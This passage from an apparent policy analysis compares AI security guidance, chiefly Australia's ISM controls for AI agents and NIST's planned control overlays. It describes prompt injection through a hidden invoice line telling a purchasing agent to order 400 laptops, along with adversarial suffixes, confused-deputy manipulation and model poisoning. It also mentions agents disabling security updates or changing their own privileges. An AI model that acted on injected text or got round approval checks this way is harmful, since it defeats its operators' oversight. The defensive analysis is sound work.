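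A company that scored zero here may still have had protections, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of them. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and some had good reason to keep them secret. Others hardly develop models, so the commitment was a poor fit for them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all published something, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully explain why the rest did not.

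The scores also do not show what difference the promises made, because no one scored the companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better.

The commitment to protecting children shows the problem with vague wording. Meta received the point for working with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did something that worked against the commitment. A stricter reader could have refused the point, and Meta could reasonably have objected, because the wording supports either view.

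But vague wording is a drafting fault that binding rules can have too. The White House results also suggest that vagueness is not the only problem. The commitment on model weights scored worst, although it was among the more concrete and included insider threat programmes and access limits.

### Suppliers who never agreed

A buyer cannot hold a supplier to advice that neither of them agreed to follow. In the DSIT survey, only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 11% required suppliers to hold any certification. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business adopted a customer database without multi-factor authentication, although the interviewee had raised the problem at the start.

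That business could have chosen another product, so its experience partly reflects what buyers are willing to insist on. Other buyers do insist on security. A large real estate company told the researchers that it now requires Cyber Essentials Plus of all new suppliers because it means an outsider has tested them. The *DWP Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, from the Department for Work and Pensions, one of Britain's largest ministries, has an annex on AI security for third parties, including a section on their compliance.

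The premise therefore holds only until the buyer puts the advice into a contract, which is easier for buyers with more bargaining power. A large department can negotiate the terms for its purchasing agent, but a shop that subscribes to the same company's chatbot usually has to accept the standard terms.

### How many organisations follow the advice

If the argument from incentives is right, few organisations will follow official advice on AI security. The British figures are mostly consistent with this, though none of them directly measures how many organisations follow the advice.

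The 2025/2026 breaches survey was the first in its series to ask about AI. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had practices or processes to manage its security risks, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no such plans. The 24% is a little hard to interpret because the group includes businesses that were only considering AI and had no AI to secure yet. Matt Stedman of the research company IFF describes an earlier survey for the same department, which reached 350 businesses in seven sectors, chosen largely because they were likely to use AI. The two samples are too different to compare over time.

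The DSIT survey also asked businesses about government guidance on security in general. When interviewers read out a list, 58% recognised at least one item, up from 38% a year earlier. The two new codes of practice on the list may explain part of that rise. Of the businesses that recognised something, 38% had made a change in response and 46% had done nothing. These figures suggest that about 22% of all businesses reported changing something because of government guidance. Some of those that did nothing may already have had the measures in place.

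When asked without a list of options, only 1% of businesses named the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's official source of security advice, as a source they had used. Outside consultants and IT providers were named by 27%. These specialists may pass official advice on to clients who have never heard of it, so awareness figures probably understate its influence.

DSIT's market study supports the idea that advice on AI security may not change practice. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers surveyed 50 firms that sell AI security services in Britain. They found that 92% knew of the government's voluntary AI Security Code of Practice, and 50% referred to it when creating or selling services. This is the closest available measure of how far official AI security guidance affects practice, but it probably overstates the effect. The firms volunteered, the sample was not statistically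 representative, and a firm can mention the code in a sales brochure without any client meeting its 13 principles. When asked what would encourage them to offer more AI security services, 70% of firms named client demand and 51% named legislation.

Voluntary security guidance has a longer record for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and doorbells, than for AI. Britain published a voluntary code for makers of these devices in 2018. A minister later concluded that change had "not been swift enough", as quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *Security and the Internet of Things*, and the government moved towards legislation. Australia issued a voluntary code in September 2020. Less than a year later, the government judged uptake insufficient and proposed mandatory standards, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. The Australian minister's foreword to the discussion paper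 for the Department of Home Affairs' *2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy* listed "voluntary measures" among the things that would not get the country where it needed to be.

These were political judgements rather than controlled comparisons. The manufacturers also had less reason to follow advice than the department with the purchasing agent, because a doorbell's maker loses little when someone hacks a customer's doorbell, whereas the department would suffer from its own agent's mistakes.

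### What advice can do that a mandate cannot

Business groups have defended the voluntary approach. In *Strengthening Australia's Cyber Security Regulations and Incentives* (2021), a submission to the Australian government, the Business Council of Australia argued that voluntary advice and positive incentives would help the whole business community become more resilient. The council's members would have borne much of the cost of new rules, but parts of its argument are sound.

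Publishing advice takes far less time than making a law. The Australian Signals Directorate put out at least four pieces of new or updated guidance between 28 July and 14 August 2026, including questions for boards to ask about AI threats and an explanation of how AI agents can take unexpected actions. Salahuddin and colleagues argue that speed asymmetry worsens all the other causes of failure they identify, so by their account fast advice is valuable even if many people ignore it. They also describe how advice can still come too late. British civil servants were already using generative AI widely when the Cabinet Office warned them in 2023 against entering sensitive data.

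Advice can also cover techniques that are not yet settled. According to DSIT, AI security services are less standardised than those for ordinary software, and services for retiring an AI system safely are limited or experimental. A rule requiring such a service would make organisations buy something that few firms yet know how to provide. Officials writing advice can instead recommend trying the service and revise the recommendation in six months.

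Advice is also open to organisations that no mandate covers. A small business can use the ISM as freely as a government department can. Small organisations often struggle with official guidance, and some told the British researchers that it was too geared to larger systems and that they wanted simple steps. But without voluntary advice, most small organisations would have no official help.

Insurers, standards bodies and courts can also give advice force later. One charity told the British researchers that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials. This gives an organisation a financial reason to follow the advice now, which partly addresses the problem of uncertain benefits. However, only 10% of businesses had a dedicated cyber insurance policy, and a further 37% had some cover within a wider one.

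Advice can become a standard, as the British code on AI security did. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* sets out a plan to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard. The result is EN 304 223, which a buyer can cite in a contract more easily than a government web page.

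The effect on legal duties is more speculative. When Australia published its draft code for connected devices, Wedutenko and Baldwin (2019), two lawyers at Clayton Utz, warned in *Draft Code of Practice* that regulators such as the consumer and competition commission might rely on the voluntary code's norms to argue that companies had to comply. A court could reason similarly about AI, so a company that gave agents broad access after several governments had publicly warned against it might find it harder to claim that it had taken reasonable care. The company would probably learn whether the court agreed only after a breach, when it was too late to change how it built the agent.

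## From advice to new numbered controls: Australia, 2024 to 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate publishes advice on AI and writes the ISM, so it can turn its own advice into numbered controls. It changed the manual's AI controls in at least six releases between June 2024 and September 2026. The joint guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out in May 2026, shortly before the last two of those releases. Much of the guide's advice has a counterpart in the later controls, often in altered form, but its strictest limit does not.

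| Release | Change | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ISM-1923 and ISM-1924 added | An outside list of ten risks; screening of odd-looking prompts |
| September 2025 | ISM-2072 added, ISM-1924 widened | Safe file formats for models |
| December 2025 | ISM-1923 withdrawn; ISM-2074 and ISM-2084 to 2094 added | Staff use of AI; safeguards for AI developers |
| March 2026 | GOV-08, ISM-2095 and ISM-2103 added | Board accountability; unapproved agents on private devices; consent for training on data |
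| June 2026 | ISM-2112 to 2114 added, among others | Outside connections, human approval and monitoring |
| September 2026 | ISM-2113 amended; ISM-2133 to 2135 and ISM-2156 to 2159 added | Identity, registration, permissions, untrusted content and logs of AI agents |

### A pointer to an outside list

The two controls of June 2024 are for developers of applications that use large language models. ISM-1923 recommends mitigating the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information Security Manual June 2024 Changes* (2024). OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, is a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. That month, the directorate also referred phone app developers to another OWASP standard in ISM-1922. Referring to OWASP's work kept the controls short and spared the directorate from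 deciding for itself which risks mattered most in a fast-moving field.

ISM-1924 names a specific technique, in which the application measures the perplexity of each user prompt, or how improbable the text is under a language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to each word given the words before it, so an average probability of one in 20 gives a perplexity of 20. Gibberish scores higher than ordinary sentences. The directorate was targeting adversarial suffixes, strings of often meaningless text that attackers add to a request so that the model produces something it would otherwise refuse.

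This control would not protect the purchasing agent from the invoice with the hidden line about 400 laptops. The line is ordinary English, so it scores low, and it arrives in an email, while the control covers only user prompts. A genuine order full of part numbers might well score higher. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2025 changes* (2025) extended ISM-1924 to all generative AI applications and widened its purpose to preventing unintended behaviour, but kept the same narrow technique.

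The September 2025 release also added ISM-2072, on storing AI models in a file format that does not allow arbitrary code execution. France's R6 has the same aim but names formats to use and to avoid. ISM-2072 describes a property instead, so it also covers unsafe formats invented later, but the technician has to find out which formats have that property.

### Eleven safeguards in place of one

In December 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate withdrew ISM-1923. In the same part of the manual it added eleven controls for AI developers, alongside ISM-2074, the control on a policy for staff use of AI. The eleven cover:

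- documentation such as model cards, which describe what a model is for and its known risks (ISM-2084)
- keeping a model's exact confidence scores away from users, since attackers can use them to imitate or probe the model (ISM-2085)
- the source and integrity of models and training data, and the validation of that data (ISM-2086 to 2088)
- monitoring of performance, limits on the rate of queries and limits on computing resources (ISM-2089 to 2091)
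- fine-grained permissions, and access to sensitive data according to a person's role (ISM-2092 and 2093)
- filters that detect and block sensitive data and improper output (ISM-2094)

The main gain is that each safeguard now has its own line in a security plan. Under ISM-1923, a developer who had dealt with eight of the ten risks might have written "largely implemented", and the authorising officer would have had to ask which two were missing. A missing rate limit is now a gap against ISM-2090. The system owner can assign it to the engineer who runs the servers, and the checks on training data to whoever collects the data.

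The directorate also regained control of the wording of the requirements. ISM-1923, as summarised in the June 2024 change note, named no edition of the list, so OWASP could change what Australian developers had to mitigate whenever it revised the list. A developer might finish the work and then find that a new edition had come out.

But the same arrangement kept the control current without any work by the directorate. If OWASP added a new kind of attack to its list, ISM-1923 arguably covered it at once. Now the directorate has to notice the attack, draft a control and wait for the next release. Companies that sell in several countries also lost a shared reference, because they could show customers anywhere the same evidence about the OWASP list, but an Australian department will now want it arranged by ISM number.

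The replacement also asked developers to carry out specific measures, such as limiting the rate of queries, which usually helps, instead of mitigating risks by whatever means worked. A developer can carry out all eleven measures and still leave a weakness that none of them addresses. None deals directly with prompt injection, and the perplexity control, which the directorate kept, catches only some of it. The December change note doesn't match the new controls to OWASP's ten entries, so anyone who had relied on ISM-1923 had to work out which risks the manual no longer covered. The change probably helped the people who manage and check systems more than the people who design them.

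### Consent and supervision

The March 2026 additions were less technical. Under ISM-2103, as the Australian Signals Directorate summarises it, nobody may train or improve an AI model on organisational data handled by AI applications unless the data's owners have given informed, explicit consent beforehand. The purchasing agent's vendor therefore could not train its next model on the department's orders without that consent. The summary does not specify whose consent is needed when the orders contain suppliers' confidential prices.

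GOV-08, the principle on the board's accountability for AI, also covers its use "in an ethical and accountable manner", in the Australian Signals Directorate's words. Principles are broad statements, and according to the March change note, organisations should support each one with administrative and technical controls proportionate to their size, complexity, operating environment and risks. A board that wanted to show its AI was "human-supervised" would therefore need a more specific control, such as a rule about which actions a person must approve.

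### The May 2026 guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, deals mainly with agents built on large language models. It groups the risks under five headings: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The first two include the excessive permissions described earlier. Behaviour risks include an agent taking a shortcut its designers never intended, such as switching off security updates because it was told to maximise uptime. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which can lead one agent to treat another's invented answer as fact. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can trace which of them caused a mistake.

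The agencies then recommend more than a hundred unnumbered practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and note whether each stage matters most to developers, vendors or operators. The practices range from improving staff's understanding of AI to requiring cryptographic proof that agents are running unmodified code. The agencies describe governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as essential prerequisites, but otherwise give little indication of which practices to do first, even though a small team with one purchasing agent could not do them all.

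Their advice on pace is clearer. An organisation should begin with well-defined, low-risk tasks, then add access and autonomy in stages that it can reverse. Until security practices and standards mature, it should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

### The first controls after the guidance

The manual's next release, in June 2026, added three controls on AI applications to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026). The guidelines refer readers to the May guide for further information.

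Under ISM-2112, organisations disable direct access to external public data sources for AI applications that process classified data. The control applies from OFFICIAL: Sensitive upwards. At that level, the purchasing agent could not search the web to check whether a new supplier exists. ISM-2113 covers human approval of risky actions. Under ISM-2114, an organisation establishes how an AI application normally behaves and performs, then monitors it for unexpected deviations. For example, if the purchasing agent usually drafts 30 orders a day, someone should check when it drafts 300.

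The three controls are in a part of the manual that covers "user applications typically installed on user workstations", such as email clients and web browsers. The purchasing agent might run on a server with nobody logged in. The controls refer to AI applications in general, so the natural reading is that they cover the agent too. But a supplier that wanted to avoid the work could point to the stated scope, which the directorate left nearly unchanged in September.

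Other June controls concern using AI for cyber defence. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, an article by the technology consultant Ghaith Kayed, describes controls on using suitable AI models to help detect incidents, find vulnerabilities and test software. Kayed notes that "suitable" is not defined. Another June control, ISM-2123, covers securely deleting a chat session's prompts and outputs when someone removes the session. Unofficial accounts need checking against the manual, since the control on detecting incidents is ISM-2117 in Kayed's article but ISM-2116 in Cybernion's *ISM June 2026 Changes* (2026), a blog post by an IRAP assessor.

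The June release also widened the scope of older controls without rewriting them. According to Kayed, the directorate's references to "software developers" now cover both humans and AI. iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills* treats the new ISM-2121, under which organisations do not use developers who lack the security skills for a task, as a vetting requirement for coders. Under the wider definition, the control could also rule out an AI coding tool. Changing one definition is a very efficient way to extend a catalogue to AI, but the older controls were written for people, and some fit AI badly.

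### Agent identity

The guide recommends that developers build each agent as a "distinct principal", with its own identity that other systems can recognise, backed by unique keys or certificates. Under ISM-2133, which the Australian Signals Directorate added in September 2026, each agent has a unique identity, separate from staff accounts and those of other agents. This rules out running the purchasing agent under an officer's login, so the logs can show the agent's actions separately from the officer's.

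ISM-2133 leaves out the cryptography, so an agent with a unique username and a weak password would apparently satisfy it. Some of the missing advice has counterparts in September controls that do not mention AI, which a system owner would miss by searching the manual only for "artificial intelligence". The guide's appendix advises replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete. ISM-2141 recommends that applications and workloads use short-lived credentials in preference to long-lived ones, and ISM-2143 recommends that they do not share credentials.

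The agencies also recommend a trusted registry of agents. They advise organisations to tie each identity in it to authorised roles, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not on it. The corresponding ISM controls are ISM-2134, which covers keeping and regularly verifying a register of AI agents, and ISM-2135, which covers its contents. ISM-2135 is more detailed than the guide. Besides the owner and business purpose, the register records each agent's identifier, identities, accounts, credentials and permissions, and the tools and data it can reach.

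The guide uses the registry to deny access to unregistered agents, but the ISM's September controls on AI agents contain nothing about denying access, so the ISM's register is only a record. If a technician sets up a second purchasing agent and forgets to register it, the agent will still work. The department will discover it only if whoever next verifies the register looks for agents that are missing from it, and the change note's summary of ISM-2134 does not specify that check.

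The September release also changed "users" to "human users" in more than 30 existing controls. This makes sense in a manual that now gives agents their own identities, but it may have opened some gaps. Under ISM-1748, in the September edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026), human users cannot change the security settings of email clients. A reader could have taken the old wording, "users", to include an agent with its own account. The new wording excludes agents, so the department has to rely on other controls to stop the purchasing agent from changing those settings.

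The change note also wrongly lists ISM-1832, on service accounts, among the amended controls, although its text and revision number did not change. The note omits ISM-1823, on office software, which did change. Someone who updated a security plan from the note alone would check the wrong entry.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access it needs. The guide recommends limiting an agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires. ISM-2156 is very similar, and limits agentic applications to the tools, functions and permissions that their intended purpose requires. Mentioning tools separately is useful because the purchasing agent may need permission to read supplier records, but it does not need a general-purpose tool that can run any query on the database.

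The technician still could not tell from ISM-2156 alone which permissions to withhold. But with ISM-2135 as well, the department has a written statement of the agent's purpose next to a list of its permissions. If the purpose is "drafts purchase orders" and the permissions include "edit bank details", anyone who reads the entry can see the mismatch. The advice against "broad" access did not allow this comparison.

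ISM-2157 deals with what the guide calls the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few rights manipulates into doing what that person could not do directly. The guide describes the problem clearly, but its recommended practices are general, such as verifying the identity of whoever calls a tool and checking authorisation at the time of each request. ISM-2157 supplies a rule. When someone invokes an agent, the agent's tools are subject both to that person's access rights and to the agent's own authorisation for the task. The agent can do only what both allow. In terms of sets, its effective permissions are the intersection:

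effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions for the task

Suppose a temporary clerk who may read orders but not supplier records asks the purchasing agent for a supplier's prices. The request fails, even though the agent itself can read those records. If the head of procurement asks the agent to approve an order, that request also fails, because the agent's own authorisation covers only drafts.

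The rule is harder to apply when nobody invokes the agent. The purchasing agent starts work when a supplier's email arrives. The supplier has no account in the department, so taking the intersection literally would leave the agent with no permissions. The department could treat the head of procurement as the user, but the head of procurement can see nearly everything, so the agent's access would be limited almost entirely by its own authorisation.

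The guide is stricter than the ISM about agents modifying their own privileges. The agencies advise prohibiting this, at least without expiry dates and a record of who granted what. The explanation above ISM-2113 gives changing privileges as an example of an action that needs human approval. Under this approach, an agent could ask for more access and a busy officer could grant it with a click.

ISM-2158, by contrast, goes further than the guide. The guide recommends validating inputs, filtering for injected instructions and considering how far a source can be trusted. ISM-2158 requires applications to treat outside content as untrusted even after checking and cleaning it, and to prevent it from changing system instructions, permissions or approval requirements. The hidden line about 400 laptops might still get past a filter and produce a bad draft, but it should not be able to remove the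 requirement for the officer's approval.

### Human approval

Under the June version of ISM-2113, an AI application had to "flag organisationally defined risky actions for human approval prior to their execution". The September version changed this to "require human approval before executing sensitive or high-impact actions".

"Require" in the September version is firmer than "flag" in the June version. A supplier might have argued that an agent met the June version if it sent the officer a notice, waited ten minutes and went ahead. The September version rules out that argument. It also no longer lets the organisation choose which actions count as risky, a freedom that a department could have abused by listing very few.

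But "organisationally defined" was also useful. The guide recommends that system designers or operators decide when an action needs approval, and that they never delegate this decision to the agent. The June wording came close to that advice by giving the decision to the organisation, but the September wording does not specify who decides. A vendor could build an agent whose language model classifies each action and requests approval only for those it classifies as "high-impact". That would go against the guide, but arguably not against the control. An attacker who misled the model about an order's importance might then avoid the approval. A cautious department should still keep its own list of high-impact actions under the new wording.

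The explanatory paragraph above ISM-2113 grew in September to include examples of high-impact actions: changing privileges, disabling security controls, making financial commitments, sending data outside the system and anything else that is irreversible. The guide's examples were system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The directorate's list is more useful for the purchasing agent, since placing an order is a financial commitment.

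According to the same paragraph, the application should show the person the proposed action, its target, the data it would disclose and the expected consequences. None of the guide's practices closely matches this one, which addresses a weakness of human approval. An officer with 200 drafts to review is more likely to stop at "order 400 laptops from a supplier added today" than at a button marked "approve". The paragraph also suggests considering dual approval for exceptionally consequential actions. For these, the guide instead suggested requiring several AI agents to agree before a person approves.

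These improvements are in the explanation, not the numbered control, so a security plan organised by control number has a line for requiring approval but none for what the officer sees on the screen. A separate problem is that an assessor may be unable to test "high-impact".

The ISM's logging control also covers slightly less than the guide. The guide recommends monitoring an agent's prompts, tool calls, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. Under ISM-2159, organisations centrally log tool calls, external requests and outputs in enough detail to support an investigation. There may be good reasons to leave out the reasoning, as the guide warns that such logs are long, repetitive and hard to use. But without it, an investigator would see that the agent drafted an order for 400 laptops but might not see why.

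### Whether the controls came from the guidance

The directorate may have written the September controls from the May guide. The same agency worked on both, the dates fit, and the manual refers to the guide. Some of the matches between the controls and the guide are also quite specific, such as the register that someone must check regularly. In September the directorate also replaced "risky" in ISM-2113 with "high-impact", the guide's term.

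But the order of publication does not prove that one text came from the other. Several of the ideas were in the manual before May, including fine-grained permissions for AI applications (December 2025, under the heading "Excessive agency") and a principle of human supervision (March 2026). The directorate may have carried these ideas from the manual into the guide and later back again, or its staff may have worked on both texts at once.

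The controls could also have other sources. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), first published on 27 May 2026, explained how organisations can use AI to strengthen their own security. It is a better match for the June controls on AI-assisted detection and testing. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* records another publication from 13 July, between the guide and the September release, on the software that surrounds a model and lets it act as an agent. The guide also cites an OWASP list of risks for agentic applications, and the manual could have drawn on that list directly.

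ISM-2112 shows why similar subjects are weak evidence. Both the control and the guide deal with AI applications that search the web, but for different reasons. The guide warns that a web page can carry a prompt injection. The directorate's stated reason for ISM-2112 is that a search can reveal classified material from the prompt. The same restriction would help with both risks.

The directorate seldom gives reasons in its change notes that could settle such questions. One exception is the December 2025 note, which explains that "passphrases" was replaced with "passwords" to match a newly finalised NIST publication. The directorate gave no such explanation for the AI controls. At most, the texts support the conclusion that the September controls overlap heavily with the May advice and that the directorate knew of that advice when it wrote them.

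### The advice that has no control

The guide's most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. None of the September additions contains this limit. ISM-2113 instead implies that an AI application may sometimes take sensitive or high-impact actions, since it sets a rule for approving them.

The two can be partly reconciled. ISM-2113 covers all AI applications, not just agents, and a low-risk task can include a high-impact step. Drafting routine orders might be low-risk overall even though sending one commits the department to pay. The guide also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, and controls to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from taking on riskier tasks. On this reading, approval is required for high-impact actions, but the agent should rarely need to take them.

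The guide is not entirely consistent either. It opens by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Organisations that followed the limit strictly would have to remove many of those systems. The agencies may have meant the limit as a cautious default for newcomers, but they did not write it that way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the version the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued in July, keeps the limit word for word.

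The directorate has not explained why the limit is not a numbered control, but there are plausible reasons. Most of the ISM sets out safeguards for systems that an organisation has already decided to have, while the limit is about whether to have them. A task's risk also depends on the whole system, which the authorising officer is responsible for judging. A flat ban on sensitive tasks would remove that judgement, and departments already using agents for such tasks would have to withdraw them or record an exception.

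The September additions also omit other advice about whether and how fast to adopt agents. The agencies suggest considering simpler solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. The department could ask suppliers to enter their invoices in a web form with fixed fields, which would leave far less room for hidden instructions and might make the agent unnecessary. The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages. An authorising officer can impose stages through a limited authorisation, as with six months of low-value drafts, but no September control prompts the officer to do so.

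The manual still links to the guide, so the limit remains as advice, and a security chief could cite it when refusing an authorisation. But a department that worked only from the numbered AI controls could have a complete set of controls and, as long as a person approved each contract, let its agent sign large ones, even though the guide advises against that use.

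## Adapting existing controls to AI: the US overlays

Unlike the Australian Signals Directorate, NIST is keeping its existing control catalogue, SP 800-53, and preparing AI overlays for it rather than writing a new set of AI controls. An overlay is a published set of additions and changes that adapts a control catalogue to a particular technology or use. In January NIST published a sample detailed enough to judge the method, but it had not issued any of the AI overlays by early December 2026.

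### How an SP 800-53 control is built

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the fifth revision of the catalogue, describes its controls as "flexible and customizable". Much of that flexibility comes from their structure.

SC-07, Boundary Protection, is a typical control. "SC" stands for the system and communications protection family. The control's base text sets out how an organisation guards the points where its system connects to others, and a separate discussion explains that text without adding requirements. An organisation can also select control enhancements, which are extra safeguards on top of the base control, numbered in brackets. SC-07(10), for example, is about preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the system.

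Many controls also contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. A control might require scans but let the organisation choose how often, so an agency that scans weekly and one that scans every three months both comply. The blanks let one catalogue serve very different systems, but they also let an agency choose an undemanding value. The Australian Signals Directorate removed a similar blank, "organisationally defined", from ISM-2113 after three months.

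Agencies rate the harm that a compromise of the system would cause as low, moderate or high, and start from the matching baseline in a companion publication, SP 800-53B, rather than from the whole catalogue. An overlay, which anyone may write, changes that starting set. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a webinar by two NIST staff, explains that an overlay can add, modify or eliminate controls and fill in their parameters. It can also explain how a control applies to a technology without changing the control's requirements.

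### RA-05 and a model that screens résumés

NIST's January sample, an annotated outline, covers predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast outcomes (NIST, 2026). In one of its two use cases, a model scans job applicants' résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. The organisation updates the model after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires.

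The clearest example in the outline is RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, which involves looking for known weaknesses in a system and fixing them.

| Part of RA-05 | In the catalogue | In the outline for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | At a frequency the organisation defines, or randomly, and when someone reports a relevant new weakness | The first blank becomes: at deployment, after significant changes to the AI model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation defines from its risk assessment |
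| How fast to fix weaknesses | Within response times the organisation defines | No change |
| Whom to tell | People or roles the organisation defines | No change |
| Discussion | Scanning in general | Consider how to cover machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, computing resources that come and go, and model files |

The outline's new value for the first blank is an improvement because it makes a significant model change a reason to scan again. Under the catalogue text alone, an agency could write "every 90 days" and comply, even if the vendor replaced the model the day after a scan.

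But "significant" is undefined, and the last part of the value leaves the organisation to fill in the blank itself. The agency also needs to know when its vendor has changed the model, and RA-05 does not ensure that it will. A scanner can find a known flaw in a software library, but it will not usually reveal that someone has planted false hiring records in the training data to favour graduates of one college.

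In its outline, NIST works through 11 controls. It adds discussion to all of them, fills in a parameter for only one, RA-05, and changes the requirement text of none. Five of the 11 are already in the baseline for moderate-impact systems, which NIST assumes the organisation has in place, so for these the overlay mostly explains how to extend existing work to AI. The other six would be additions. NIST lists 48 more controls that it might include, ranging from input validation to automatic voltage controls for power equipment.

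The overlays are therefore meant to supplement other controls. NCTR, an association of American teachers' pension systems, quotes NIST's warning that they "will not be a comprehensive set of controls for securing an enterprise". An organisation that applied the overlay to its résumé model without ordinary account management or an incident response plan would have large gaps in its security.

### Sixteen months without a public draft

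NIST started the project after feedback at a workshop on AI and cyber security. Pillitteri and Vassilev described existing guidelines as often "very high-level" and saw a need for ones that people could assess consistently. NIST (2025) released a concept paper on 14 August 2025. It proposed five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
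- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers.

The purchasing agent would belong to the third if an American agency ran it. NIST's January plan covers both kinds of agent system in the last of five reports, after an overview and volumes on predictive AI, generative AI and developers.

The timetable has slipped at least twice. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published the outline instead, took comments until 13 February, and promised drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June. It planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". In early December 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence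 Systems*, still offered only the concept paper and the outline, with no public draft or final version of any overlay.

The main change since January is the project's name. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS) to comply with *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September.

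Despite the new name, the overlays still cover ordinary AI systems, not only those more capable than people. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the order changes the term agencies use for AI but keeps the existing legal definition. A model that sorts résumés is thus a "super intelligence system". The order also leaves earlier documents unaltered, so the outline still refers to AI while the project page refers to SI, and anyone searching for federal guidance now has to try both terms. Wiley Rein also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. A supplier might have to present the same evidence to an American agency as "SI" controls and to an Australian department as "AI" controls.

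### New dangers in old categories

To build an overlay, NIST starts with its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It matches each attack to existing controls, identifies the controls organisations should already have, and adapts the rest to the use case. Each control in the outline ends with codes for the attacks it addresses.

This can scatter the controls against one danger across the catalogue. In the webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev used model poisoning as an example and listed 11 controls that might help against it, with more to follow. The list included least privilege, change control, malicious code protection and supply chain controls. Each is sensible, since an attacker who can't reach the model file can't alter it. But none has "poisoning" in its name, and an official checking whether a system is protected against it has to look through at least 11 entries. The ISM instead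 groups its checks against poisoning in ISM-2086 to ISM-2088.

Some existing controls fit AI well. AC-06, Least Privilege, already covers both users and processes that act on their behalf, so it plausibly applied to AI agents before anyone wrote an overlay. In the outline, NIST confirms that AC-06 covers AI agents and suggests that organisations consider giving each training pipeline or other automated service a unique identity. Eight months later, the Australian Signals Directorate made a similar idea a numbered control, ISM-2133.

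SC-07(10), on exfiltration, needs more adapting to cover AI. Someone can extract training data from a model by asking it well-chosen questions, without copying any files, and the traffic might look normal at the firewall. NIST counts this as exfiltration, which gives security staff who have never thought about extraction attacks a reason to test for them.

The fit is much worse for SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands. The catalogue text is about operating system commands, such as an instruction to delete a folder. For AI, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system-level commands, much as programmers check web form input for database commands. That may help with a résumé that contains a hidden command. It would not help with the invoice containing a plain-English instruction for the purchasing agent to order 400 laptops, because that instruction is not a system command. The outline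 covers only predictive AI, so the later volumes may handle prompt injection better. Still, a reader could conclude from this entry that filtering for commands is the right approach to prompt injection.

SC-05(03), on detecting denial-of-service attacks, has a similar problem. These attacks normally make a system unavailable, for instance by flooding it with traffic, but NIST also includes corrupted data and slightly altered inputs that make a model perform badly. A team that monitors availability would not detect such an attack on a résumé-ranking model, because the model could stay online while ranking the wrong people first.

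### What an overlay inherits

Some existing controls fit AI awkwardly, but Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that overlays can use SP 800-53A, NIST's published procedures for assessing the catalogue's controls, and that many organisations already know the controls. An assessor who has tested RA-05 on email servers knows to ask for scan reports. For the résumé model, the assessor could also ask for a list of model changes and check that a scan followed each significant one.

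Existing assessment procedures are less useful when the overlay gives a control a new meaning. An assessor who followed the procedure for SI-03(08) would look at how the system detects operating system commands, and might never examine what the model does with a résumé. The system could pass without that check because NIST put the AI material in the control's discussion and left the requirement unchanged.

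A new control avoids this because it can be written for the specific danger. ISM-2158, which covers untrusted outside content, describes the purchasing agent's problem almost exactly. But assessors had no established way to test ISM-2158 when it was published. Someone has to decide what evidence would show that an email cannot change an agent's permissions, and assessors may disagree.

The two methods can also be combined. NIST asked reviewers of the outline to point out gaps that might require new controls or enhancements outside SP 800-53, and prompt injection would be a good candidate.

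### Speed

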